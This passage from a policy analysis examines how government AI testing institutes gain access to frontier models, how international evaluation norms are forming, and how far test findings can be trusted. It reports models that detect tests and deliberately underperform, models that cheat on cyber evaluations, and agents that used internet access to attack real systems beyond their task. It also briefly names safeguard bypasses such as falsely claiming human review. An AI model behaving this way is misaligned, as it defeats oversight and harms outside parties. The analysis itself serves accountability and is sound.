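The network that Fort had in mind now has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Before the network first met in November 2024, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) urged it to seek agreement on what a company's safety framework should contain. The members have worked more narrowly on measuring and evaluating AI. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from the name and renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

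In February 2026 the members published a list of points they agreed on: testers should decide what an evaluation is for before running it, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and report their uncertainty. They did not agree on whether an evaluation should start from a risk model, which is an account of how a capability could lead to harm. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, some participants pointed out that evaluations do not always measure risk. A general mathematics test, for example, does not. But officials need a risk model to set a threshold, so the members have not agreed on the step that connects a test to a rule.

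In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first full guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), for outside testers who run existing tests and use software, often another AI model, to mark the answers. It recommends that testers first check that a test measures the ability they care about, that the model has not seen the questions in training, and that the leading models' scores are not all too high to tell them apart. Testers should also compare a sample of the automatic marks with human judgements. They should use the same marking scheme for every model, but may vary the prompts to find the best each model can do, provided they record every change.

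This guidance is good, but it covers only part of what institutes do. It leaves out tests of safeguards, experiments on how much a model helps people, problems specific to AI agents that carry out long tasks, and the interpretation of results. AISI's simulated network attack and its study of virus protocols would fall largely outside it. The members plan to work on agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

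The guidance does provide a documented case of one advisory body influencing a group of such bodies. In February, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) claimed that the members' agreement reflected much of CAISI's work, including its draft guidance on automated tests. NIST has an interest in overstating its own influence, but the network's July document supports the claim. It names CAISI's draft as its main foundation and takes three design principles from it: comparability between models, realism and cost control.

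The July guidance refers to the requirement in the EU's Code that evaluations be valid and reproducible. The guidance came out a year after the Code, so it can't have shaped the text, but it could still affect how people apply it. The Code requires state-of-the-art evaluations without defining what that means, and the AI Office could reasonably look to guidance from ten governments' testers, including its own.

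NIST also has a route into the formal standards bodies. Its consortium, which brought together more than 280 organisations in 2023, is to write "zero drafts", early versions of standards for submission to the private bodies. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* says that one of the consortium's six task groups will write zero drafts on testing. Providing the first draft gives government scientists some control over the starting point, although the private bodies' members can rewrite it.

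### Repairs after private tests

The quickest route is for government testers to report flaws directly to developers, without going through a standard. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. It also said that AISI had submitted more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some of these reports led to changes. Anthropic announced the same month that it had restructured part of its safeguards after government testers found a general way around them.

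This is strong evidence of influence, because a specific finding led to a specific repair and the company said so. But both companies had a reason to publicise successful cooperation, and they published no list of the findings they chose to ignore. The repairs also don't oblige other companies to act. A competitor whose product has the same flaw may never hear of it, whereas a standard based on the finding would apply to every company that adopted it.

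### Two assessments for the whole world

The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel review existing research for governments in general, so they are further from any particular rule.

More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, published on 3 February 2026. An advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU and the UN, backs the report (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). Governments' nominees can comment, but the independent writers decide what the report includes. The writers describe evidence and do not recommend policies, a rule that probably makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to support the same report.

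The 2026 edition covers capabilities, risks and ways of managing those risks. Some of its findings are directly relevant to standards even without a recommendation. For instance, some models can now detect when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. A standard that relies on testing before release assumes that a model will behave much the same afterwards, so its writers have to account for this finding.

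Other findings describe what companies have already done. Several developers added stronger safeguards in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons. The report recorded this change but did not cause it. Someone who compares the report with the rules in force a few years from now could easily think the report came before the safeguards.

The UN panel has a firmer mandate and a much shorter record. Its founding resolution, 79/325, also set up a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments discuss the panel's findings. The resolution calls for an annual summary that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and it excludes military uses of AI. The UN chose the members from more than 2,600 candidates (UN, 2026), and Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel.

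The panel's preliminary report covers seven areas, including security, the economy, human rights and child safety (UN News, 2026), so it is much broader than the institutes' work on frontier models. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments not to wait, but left them to decide what to do. The second Global Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, according to Fudan University.

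No binding AI law or formal standard seems to cite either assessment as the reason for a requirement. The EU agreed the AI Act before the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out, and the UN panel is too new to have been cited. The Code names the EU Scientific Panel and the network of institutes among the sources that signatories should consider, but not either global assessment. The best evidence of influence is indirect. The academics who advised California drew on the report's first edition, including its division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and their advice helped shape the state's law.

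Climate policy shows how an assessment without recommendations can still change the law. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) described what it would take to limit warming to 1.5°C, without telling governments to do it. The UK's Climate Change Committee relied on that work when it advised ministers in May 2019 to aim for net zero emissions by 2050, and the target became law the following month. Most countries do not have a comparable body for AI. AISI provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, but it has no mandate to turn the findings into a target for ministers, and ministers would not have to respond if it did.

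The two AI assessments are also not fully independent of each other, since Bengio leads one and co-leads the other. Agreement between them is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two unrelated groups. He also led part of the work on the Code, so a similar idea in all three documents may reflect his influence rather than three separate judgements.

### Measuring danger and accepting it

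Advisers have clearly had more effect on how people measure AI risks than on how much risk they accept. The network of institutes has agreed on methods but does not cover how to interpret the results. The experts who wrote the EU's Code specified in some detail how to assess a risk, but left each company to define what is acceptable. AI Frontiers calls this a gap and would prefer regulators to set common limits in future, but accepts that such limits are hard to define for every risk while the field is so young.

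The American government has decided what risk is acceptable without waiting for a standard. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI to delay the public release of its GPT-5.6 model because of concerns about cyberattacks. Two White House offices reportedly made the decision, and officials were to approve customers one by one during a preview period. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (2026), supports the intervention but complains that the government had no defined standard for what makes a model safe to release. The delay was reportedly meant in part to give officials time to finish their testing framework.

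This pattern arises because companies and governments fight harder over standards that limit how dangerous a model may be than over standards for checking test scoring. Such a limit can keep a product off the market, while checking the scoring takes testers some time. Scientists also have good reason to leave these limits to accountable politicians.

Still, the division gives the people who write measurement standards more power than it might seem. Suppose a model succeeds on 40% of a test with ordinary prompts and on 60% after testers spend a week improving the prompts. If a rule restricts models that reach 50%, whether this model is restricted depends on which prompts the standard requires. The network's guidance allows either approach, so a government that adopts it still has to choose between them.

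### Britain's plan for the G20

The British government hopes to go beyond measurement. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that Britain wanted to act as an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles and standards on frontier AI. He said this would be the main focus of the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. President Trump has promised to resist attempts to rein in the technology, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. A year before Burnham's speech, an American official told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

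The G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block any text it disliked. Britain also has limited room to press the point, because AISI's access to new American models depends partly on the White House. The White House had just cut off that access, then restored it after a British minister lobbied.

The AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) are an encouraging precedent. The OECD drew on the work of an expert group to write them, and the G20 adopted principles taken from them in 2019. The United States supported them during Trump's first term. EU legislators later based the AI Act's definition of an AI system largely on the OECD's, so advice from experts without statutory powers reached binding law. But the 2019 principles were very general, and a definition is much easier to agree on than a limit on risk.

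The G20 would be more likely to agree on a text about how to evaluate models than on one about which models are too dangerous to release, because the United States has already agreed to much of the first text's content through the network. China would be a separate difficulty. It belongs to the G20 but not to the network, and NIST describes countering authoritarian influence as one of CAISI's aims in taking part. Chinese officials would have some reason to ask to help write the methods before accepting them.

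## What evidence can an AI body obtain by asking?

AISI has been able to test many American models because their developers agreed, and this testing is part of why Britain can offer itself as an honest broker. What AISI and CAISI have and haven't received since 2023 shows roughly how much an advisory body can obtain by asking.

### From Bletchley Park to Mythos Preview

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let AISI test their models before release. A few months later, Politico reported that the institute had been unable to get access to some of them. In May 2024, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned that this, if true, would undermine AISI's mission, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*.

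The MPs asked the government which models AISI had tested before release, how it had tested them, what it had found, and whether developers had made changes as a result or refused to. They also asked the government to name any developer that had denied access, with the developer's reasons. Computer Weekly asked the science department whether AISI had tested every model that the companies had promised, and got no reply.

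These were good questions because, under voluntary access, a developer can withhold a model, supply it too late for thorough testing, or supply it on time and ignore the results. A minister who says only that testing is going well could be concealing any of these failures.

Access did improve. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before release. By April 2026 AISI had enough standing for Anthropic to share Claude Mythos Preview with it.

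### Two institutes with unequal budgets

AISI has about 100 staff, who come from universities, technology companies and the intelligence agencies. It has £360 million (about $480 million) of public money, while CAISI was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to the New York Times article in The Indian Express. These sums aren't directly comparable, because AISI's appears to cover several years. The Associated Press, in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, puts CAISI's annual budget at about an eighth of AISI's, which implies roughly $80 million a year for AISI.

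Money probably helps an institute get access to models as well as use that access, since a developer has more reason to share a model with testers who are good enough to find something. AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year. That is a lot for a British official, but many of the staff gave up packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies.

People who understand frontier models have often worked for or invested in the companies that build them. AISI's co-founder and chair, Ian Hogarth, sold his shares in Anthropic after he joined. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, gave up his shares in the company to become CAISI's director in April 2026. The White House had him removed after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*).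 The head of NIST, CAISI's parent institute, has also served as CAISI's acting director since then.

CAISI still secured additional formal agreements during this period. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to let it test unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements, which they had recently renegotiated. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) describes these five companies as all the major American developers, although Meta isn't among them.

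By then the centre had completed more than 40 assessments. In work with Anthropic, its testers found they could get past the model's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by substituting characters. Anthropic fixed both weaknesses. But readers can't tell from the total how thorough the assessments were or how many led to a change. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its results.

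Developers have their own reasons to cooperate. They get expert testing at public expense. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, said that companies try to fix what his team finds and then report back. Ronald Lewis of the security company Black Duck told SecureWorld that taking part makes a company look responsible and stimulates demand for security products. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, adds that giving the American government early access may help a company win public contracts.

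The same commentary describes developers as reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. An adviser without powers may therefore find it easier to get access to a model, because a company risks less by showing a flaw to someone who can't fine it. Asking works best when the company wants to know about the flaw, and companies have little reason to give an adviser evidence that would mainly embarrass them.

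### Washington asks to go first

In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Under it, the American government asks developers for a preview of "covered models" before any other trusted partner sees them. The preview is voluntary, and the capability level at which a model counts as covered is classified, so outsiders can't tell which models the request applies to or whether a developer has complied.

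Ten days after the order, the commerce secretary told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. He cited national security, and the government was concerned about a possible way around the models' safeguards. The instruction covered Anthropic's foreign employees and, as worded, would also have covered AISI's British testers. Anthropic cut off all its customers because it could not easily separate foreign nationals from the others.

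The government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 in July. Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards and offered the government more early access to end the dispute, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Access offered to get an export ban lifted is barely voluntary. CAISI may get more evidence this way than AISI can, because it asks on behalf of a government that can hurt the company in other ways.

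The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that it had not disclosed the document, the measures or the starting date. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Foreign testers who have to wait for an American review can't plan around it without knowing its length and content.

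### The autumn of 2026

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners in Project Glasswing, a group it had formed around the original Mythos. AISI had not tested the model. The Financial Times first reported this, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the main point in a letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee. De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He also wrote that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

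The Financial Times also reported that comparable American organisations did get Mythos 5.1, and that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. It said this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from AISI before launch, which seems to conflict with the reports that worried MPs in 2024. Anthropic gave no public reason, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

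The restricted release made the loss more serious. When a company sells a model to everyone, testers can at least buy a subscription after release and examine the public version. Only approved partners could use Mythos 5.1, so AISI didn't have that fallback. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, didn't have Mythos 5.1 either, although it began testing the older Mythos 5 that month after months of talks. Developers tend to restrict the models they consider most dangerous, so those are the models for which outside testers depend most on the developer's permission.

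Analysts disagreed about how much to infer from the case of one model. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called it "just the start of what is to come". He argued that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years was not serious. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thought the case set a worrying precedent for safety, and noted that AISI has more capacity than CAISI. That difference matters because if a model goes only to American government testers, the less well-equipped institute may do the testing.

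The problem appeared to widen later in the month. Anthropic and OpenAI both launched new models on 22 September. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked the two companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Its anonymous sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An unnamed British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose article appeared in Business Standard.

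The accounts of three unnamed people in or close to two governments are fairly good evidence that the White House made a request, but weaker evidence of its scope. The senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, yet AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra only weeks before. Both could be true if American agencies had already finished with Astra. In its statement at the time, the British government neither confirmed nor denied the request, but said that AISI was continuing to work closely with the American government and the companies.

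On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its policy after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Narayan announced the next day that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", Google's newest. He said the government had worked to "retain" access, which avoided admitting that it had lost access. The Indian Express noted that ministers have never confirmed a wider loss.

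Narayan named only one model, Google's Argon, so his announcement didn't establish that Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies in Politico's report, had started sharing new models again. When pressed on whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the announcement placed no new obligation on developers.

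Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the loss of access and its return. That is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so the restriction may have begun earlier or ended on a different day. The public record doesn't show how many models AISI missed or how much testing time it lost.

AISI also caused some of that autumn's disruption itself. In August it disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had used their internet access to act against real people and systems outside the task. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered its test design, so for part of the dispute it could not have run them even if every developer had sent it every model. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that most evaluation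 work could resume that week.

AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, published on 1 December, are evidence that OpenAI was still cooperating. Both models broke into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest practice network so far, in every run they completed. AISI ran them with their safeguards disabled, which would normally require the developer's help, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that AISI plans to give other companies' models the same test. By early December, the evidence of renewed access was therefore clearer for OpenAI and Google than for Anthropic.

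### What each kind of access can answer

AISI's "access" to a model may mean that its staff can type questions into it or that they can read its internal workings, and the difference determines which risks they can assess. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts access into three levels, drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. The project, which Google supported, dealt with private evaluators rather than government regulators, but the levels describe what anyone can learn from a closed model.

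With *black-box* access, a tester sends the model requests and reads its answers. *Grey-box* access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigned to each piece of text, and may let the tester train the model further. *White-box* access includes the weights, the training data and the company's internal documents. Hurel and colleagues also describe four kinds of assessment, which examine what dangerous things a model can do, what it tends to do without instructions, whether its safeguards hold, and how much it helps a person who means harm.

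| What the tester gets | Level in the RUSI study | Question it helps to answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Black-box | Do the safeguards stop an ordinary user? | What the model could do if they failed |
| A version without safeguards | Depends on how the developer supplies it | How much harm could the model help with? | How often a criminal would get past the safeguards |
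| Full internal reasoning | Grey-box | Does the model recognise tests, or plan to deceive? | Whether the written reasoning reflects the real cause |
| Weights | White-box | What could a thief do with a stolen copy? | Why the model learned what it did |
| Training records | Grey-box for summaries, white-box for the full data | Had the model already seen the test questions? | How it will behave in new situations |
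| Company staff | Not listed | Who noticed a warning sign, and what did they do? | Whatever staff don't know or won't discuss |

The first two rows answer different halves of the same question. Suppose testers send two models 1,000 requests for help with a weapon through the public interface, and each refuses 990 times. The models look equally safe. The testers then get versions without safeguards and find that the first model's answers are correct 40% of the time and the second's only 4%. If the answers that slip past the safeguards are equally good, each request has a 0.4% chance of producing correct help from the first model and a 0.04% chance from the second. A criminal who sends 500 separate requests would get at least one correct answer with a probability of

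1 − 0.996^500, or about 87%, from the first model, and
1 − 0.9996^500, or about 18%, from the second.

The reduced-safeguard versions that developers have supplied to CAISI and AISI are valuable because testers with only the public interface could not have told the models apart. Testers also needed the public interface, because the unprotected versions would not have shown how often a criminal gets an answer at all.

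Grey-box access helps testers measure rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 100,000 attempts, a black-box tester needs about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. A grey-box tester who can see the model's probabilities for each token can multiply them to calculate the chance of that answer directly. This method works only for the exact wordings the tester thinks to check, so ordinary testing is still needed.

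Internal reasoning matters because models can behave differently when they detect a test. Many frontier models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers often show users only a summary. The full text may show that a model identified a possible test and deliberately underperformed. Finding no sign of this is weaker evidence, since a model can act on something it never writes down. Hurel and colleagues cite a related argument by Stephen Casper and others that black-box testers may misidentify why a model responded as it did because they don't know how the company designed it.

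Testers who have the weights can look for behaviour that their questions did not bring out, and can find out how little it would cost a thief to remove the safeguards from a stolen copy. Grey-box access also allows some of this second kind of testing, because a developer can let outsiders train a model further through an interface without giving them the weights.

Training records would show whether a model saw the test questions during training, a problem raised in the international network's guidance. AISI's researchers can't check directly by searching the training data, so they have to look for indirect signs or write tests that nobody has seen. New tests are slow to build. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it the first time AISI used it. The computing for that model's typical successful run cost only $168. AISI was probably limited much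 more by permission and test-building than by computing power.

Company staff can explain things that no test of a finished model will reveal, such as whether an engineer raised a concern during training and what managers did about it. A tester can learn some of this from documents, but only if somebody wrote it down.

### Why developers hesitate

Developers have security and commercial reasons to refuse the deeper levels of access. Hurel and colleagues identify seven security risks of outside access, including theft of the model, tampering, and the loss of testers' passwords. A criminal who steals a model's weights can run it without safeguards, and the company can't get the weights back. Training records could help a competitor build a similar model. The British government's 2025 plan for AI assurance found that outside evaluators struggled to get the information they needed, partly for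 these reasons.

A company can reduce the danger without refusing access by letting testers examine a model's internal workings on the company's own computers, for a limited time and without copying anything. Hurel and colleagues recommend principles of this kind, such as giving people access only to what their task requires. But there is no agreement on how much access is enough. The EU's Code of Practice requires "sufficient" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the word, so a company can offer the public interface, a tester can ask for the weights, and both can claim to be reasonable.

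AISI's August incident probably made such negotiations harder. A developer deciding whether to send an unreleased model with its safeguards off will want to know that the tester can contain it. The institute's new controls therefore protect the public and are also partly a condition of future access.

### What cooperation has delivered

AISI and CAISI have asked for and obtained the best evidence of what a frontier model can do without restrictions, sometimes before the model's release. Developers have fixed some of the weaknesses the testers found. In 2023, it was far from obvious that competing companies would give unreleased products to a government that couldn't compel them to.

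Under this arrangement, the institutes have obtained much less evidence about how companies make their models. Nothing in the public record suggests that either institute routinely receives the weights or training data of closed models, or can question the staff who worked on them. An adviser limited to finished models can report that a model behaves dangerously, but may have little to contribute to a standard for training safer ones.

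A tester may also miss incidents inside companies, because it can request a particular model but can't ask about an escape or near miss it has never heard of. On 16 October 2026, CAISSI (formerly CAISI) and two American security agencies published guidance on incidents in which AI agents take significant actions without being told to. They ask developers to share details of such incidents and near misses with CAISSI and the National Security Agency, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Sharing the AI-specific details is voluntary, so a low number of reports could mean that little went wrong or that companies didn't report incidents.

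If developers withdrew access to their closed models, AISI could still learn something from open-weight models, which anyone can download. AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had cyber skills similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. An institute without developers' cooperation could therefore estimate roughly what the best closed models could do about half a year earlier. That estimate would be of some use to a committee revising a standard, but would come too late for a decision about releasing a new model.

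Voluntary access has also not produced a regular public account of who shared what. MPs asked for such an account. More than two years later, the public learned from a newspaper that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1, and the fact was put on the record only through a letter to a committee chair.

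## Are findings credible when a developer can refuse to be tested?

When the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1, readers could conclude that Anthropic was hiding a flaw, limiting access to a dangerous model as much as possible, or doing what the American government wanted. Anthropic's reason also affects how far to trust AISI's other findings. If developers hold back their worst models, the models AISI does test will make the industry look safer than it is.

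### Credible, relevant and legitimate

*Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), a study of how research reaches decision-makers, suggests that scientific advice is more likely to have an effect when its users find it relevant, credible and legitimate. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) defines the three terms. Advice is relevant ("salient" in the paper) if it bears on a choice somebody has to make and arrives in time. It is credible if its audience thinks it meets scientific standards, and legitimate if its audience thinks the process was fair and considered the right interests.

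People may ignore advice that lacks even one of these qualities. Governments largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment, for example, because they had little interest in the questions its scientists had asked. The evidence comes from case studies in fields such as water management, farming and fisheries, which are better for showing that each quality can matter than for measuring how much.

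AISI published its results on Mythos Preview within a week of the announcement, which made them relevant. A Brazilian official might also find them credible but object that Brazil had no say in what AISI tested. Becoming more relevant can also make an adviser less credible, which is the worry about CAISI's new reporting line to the White House.

Credibility in this sense depends on what people believe. Cash and colleagues point out that people who can't evaluate a result themselves judge it by the process behind it, the people involved and the organisation's track record. Hardly anyone outside AISI can repeat its tests of an unreleased model, so outsiders could easily trust its findings more or less than the evidence deserves. There are at least three reasons to trust them less: developers choose which models to submit, AISI needs developers' goodwill, and developers may influence what AISI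 publishes.

### What a refusal reveals

Economists have a well-known argument that people infer bad news from silence. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that buyers will expect any product information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable. Sanford Grossman reached a similar result that year.

Suppose five developers have models with safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each knows its model's score and can prove it at no cost. Buyers who don't know a model's score assume it is the average, 3, so the developer with a 5 publishes. The other four average 2.5, so the developers with 4 and 3 do better by publishing too. That leaves an average of 1.5, so the developer with a 2 publishes, and buyers can work out that the last model scores 1. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) calls this the "unraveling" argument. If it applied to frontier AI, AISI would hardly need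 a power to compel testing, because only the developer with the worst model would refuse.

In practice, companies withhold a lot of information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argued that managers can do this even when disclosure wouldn't help a competitor, because investors can't be sure whether a silent manager has anything to disclose.

Suppose only five of ten developers have tested their models, again with scores from 1 to 5. The untested models also average 3, and buyers can't tell which developers have results. The developers whose models scored 1 and 2 can now stay silent. Buyers see seven silent developers, whose models average about 2.6, so both bad models look better than they are. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives a similar example, in which a seller with a poor product hides among sellers whose tests were inconclusive.

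The audience also has to be suspicious enough of silence. *The Dog that Did Not Bark*, a study of company earnings forecasts, models a stock market in which investors treat silence as better news than they should. Companies then feel less pressure to disclose, and fewer do. If ministers put every refusal down to scheduling, fewer AI developers might agree to testing for the same reason.

Refusals can still be informative when some are innocent. Imagine 1,000 models, of which one in five is seriously flawed. Developers withhold half of the flawed models from testers, and a tenth of the sound ones. The probability that a withheld model is flawed is then

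(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.10 / 0.18, or about 56%.

The probability of a flaw was 20% before the refusal, so testers should take the refusal seriously. Suppose a government order also keeps 60% of all models from the testers, regardless of quality, and developers treat the remaining 40% as before. A refusal then raises the probability of a flaw only to 24%.

| Group of models | Flawed | Sound | Share flawed |
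|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Withheld, no government order | 100 | 80 | 56% |
| Tested, no government order | 100 | 720 | 12% |
| Withheld, with the order | 160 | 512 | 24% |
| Tested, with the order | 40 | 288 | 12% |

The models that developers submit for testing are also better than average. Even with perfect tests, an institute that found serious flaws in 12% of the models it received would be wrong to conclude that 12% of all models had them.

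Anthropic's refusal in September 2026 looks more like the case with the order. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior American official as saying that Washington wanted to secure its own systems before partners received new models. According to ITPro, Mythos 5.1 also had relaxed safeguards, which was a reason to limit who could use it. Comparable American organisations did receive the model, which would have been unlikely if Anthropic were trying to hide a flaw. The refusal was therefore probably weak evidence about the model's safety, although someone who heard about it before the White House's request became public could reasonably have been more suspicious.

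A developer's refusal to be tested should raise more suspicion now than it did before October, when the White House reportedly dropped its objection. That objection had been the best innocent explanation for refusing.

This reasoning is possible only if people hear about the refusal. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that Narayan, the AI minister, answered that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models AISI was testing or could access. He cited commercial and security sensitivities and said AISI aimed to publish results where possible.

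Under that policy, an outsider can see only that AISI has published nothing about a model. In the example without a government order, suppose the institute publishes results for half of the models it tests, regardless of what it finds, and never mentions refusals. Then 590 of the 1,000 models have no published result, and 150 of those are flawed. An outsider who sees no report can raise the probability of a flaw only from 20% to 25%, compared with 56% if they knew the developer had refused testing.

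### Criticising a company you depend on

An institute that wants access to a developer's next model has a reason to go easy on the current one. Even without a threat, staff know who can end the arrangement, and may choose milder wording or an experiment less likely to embarrass the developer. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) makes a similar point about private evaluation firms, whose access AI companies can limit or end. It contrasts AI testing with American car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and publish the data. Those researchers can buy cars from a dealer, so a manufacturer that dislikes their results can't stop them from testing its next model.

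AISI has nevertheless published findings unfavourable to its partners. In July 2026, it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. On 28 September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software or services that a target relies on) more often than OpenAI's earlier models. On 23 October, it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued such an attack during AISI's own testing incident.

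OpenAI was still cooperating in December, after the report on GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's case is harder to interpret because the company withheld Mythos 5.1 soon after AISI disclosed the testing incident. It may have disliked the publicity or doubted that AISI could contain its models, but the White House's policy alone would explain the refusal. AISI's October analysis at least suggests that losing access to one Anthropic model did not deter it from criticising another.

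This record is good evidence that AISI sometimes criticises its partners, but much weaker evidence that it does so as often as it should, because its publications wouldn't show any findings it had softened or dropped. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that AISI's "trusted relationships" let it test models that represent large jumps in capability, according to Mint. He is probably right, so a serious quarrel with a developer would put that access at risk.

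### Who controls the text?

Developers have some legitimate reasons to read a report before the public does. They can correct factual errors, and they need time to fix a weakness before criminals learn how to exploit it. But letting developers check a report for secrets can end up giving them the power to approve its conclusions.

METR was unusually open in August 2025 when it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of METR's report on GPT-5, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information for the evaluation. METR added that the other reports on its website had not been subject to this requirement. The disclosure lets readers decide how much to discount a favourable conclusion, though it doesn't show that OpenAI changed anything important. Without such a disclosure, readers can't tell whether a developer only checked a report or could have blocked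 it.

The "commercial" sensitivities Narayan mentions are a worrying reason for withholding results, because almost any serious weakness in a product is commercially sensitive, and serious weaknesses are the ones the public most needs to know about. Security is a better reason, but it usually justifies only leaving out the details of an attack or waiting for a fix, not hiding the fact that testers found a weakness.

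An institute would need a narrower rule to keep its editorial independence, and could write one into its agreements with developers. The developer would get a fixed period, say 30 days, to correct factual errors and ask for the removal of trade secrets or instructions that would help an attacker. The institute would decide on each request, keep control of the conclusions, and state in the report what kinds of material it had removed. If the release was less than 30 days away, the institute could publish a short summary first.

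Governments may also want to change a report, as CAISSI's critics fear. AISI is part of the British government, which has an interest in good relations with Washington and the companies. In December 2026 the prime minister asked AISI to publish a letter in which it had briefed him on the growing risks of AI, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. That decision was welcome, but an editorially independent institute would make it itself rather than depend on ministers.

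### Checks that developers don't control

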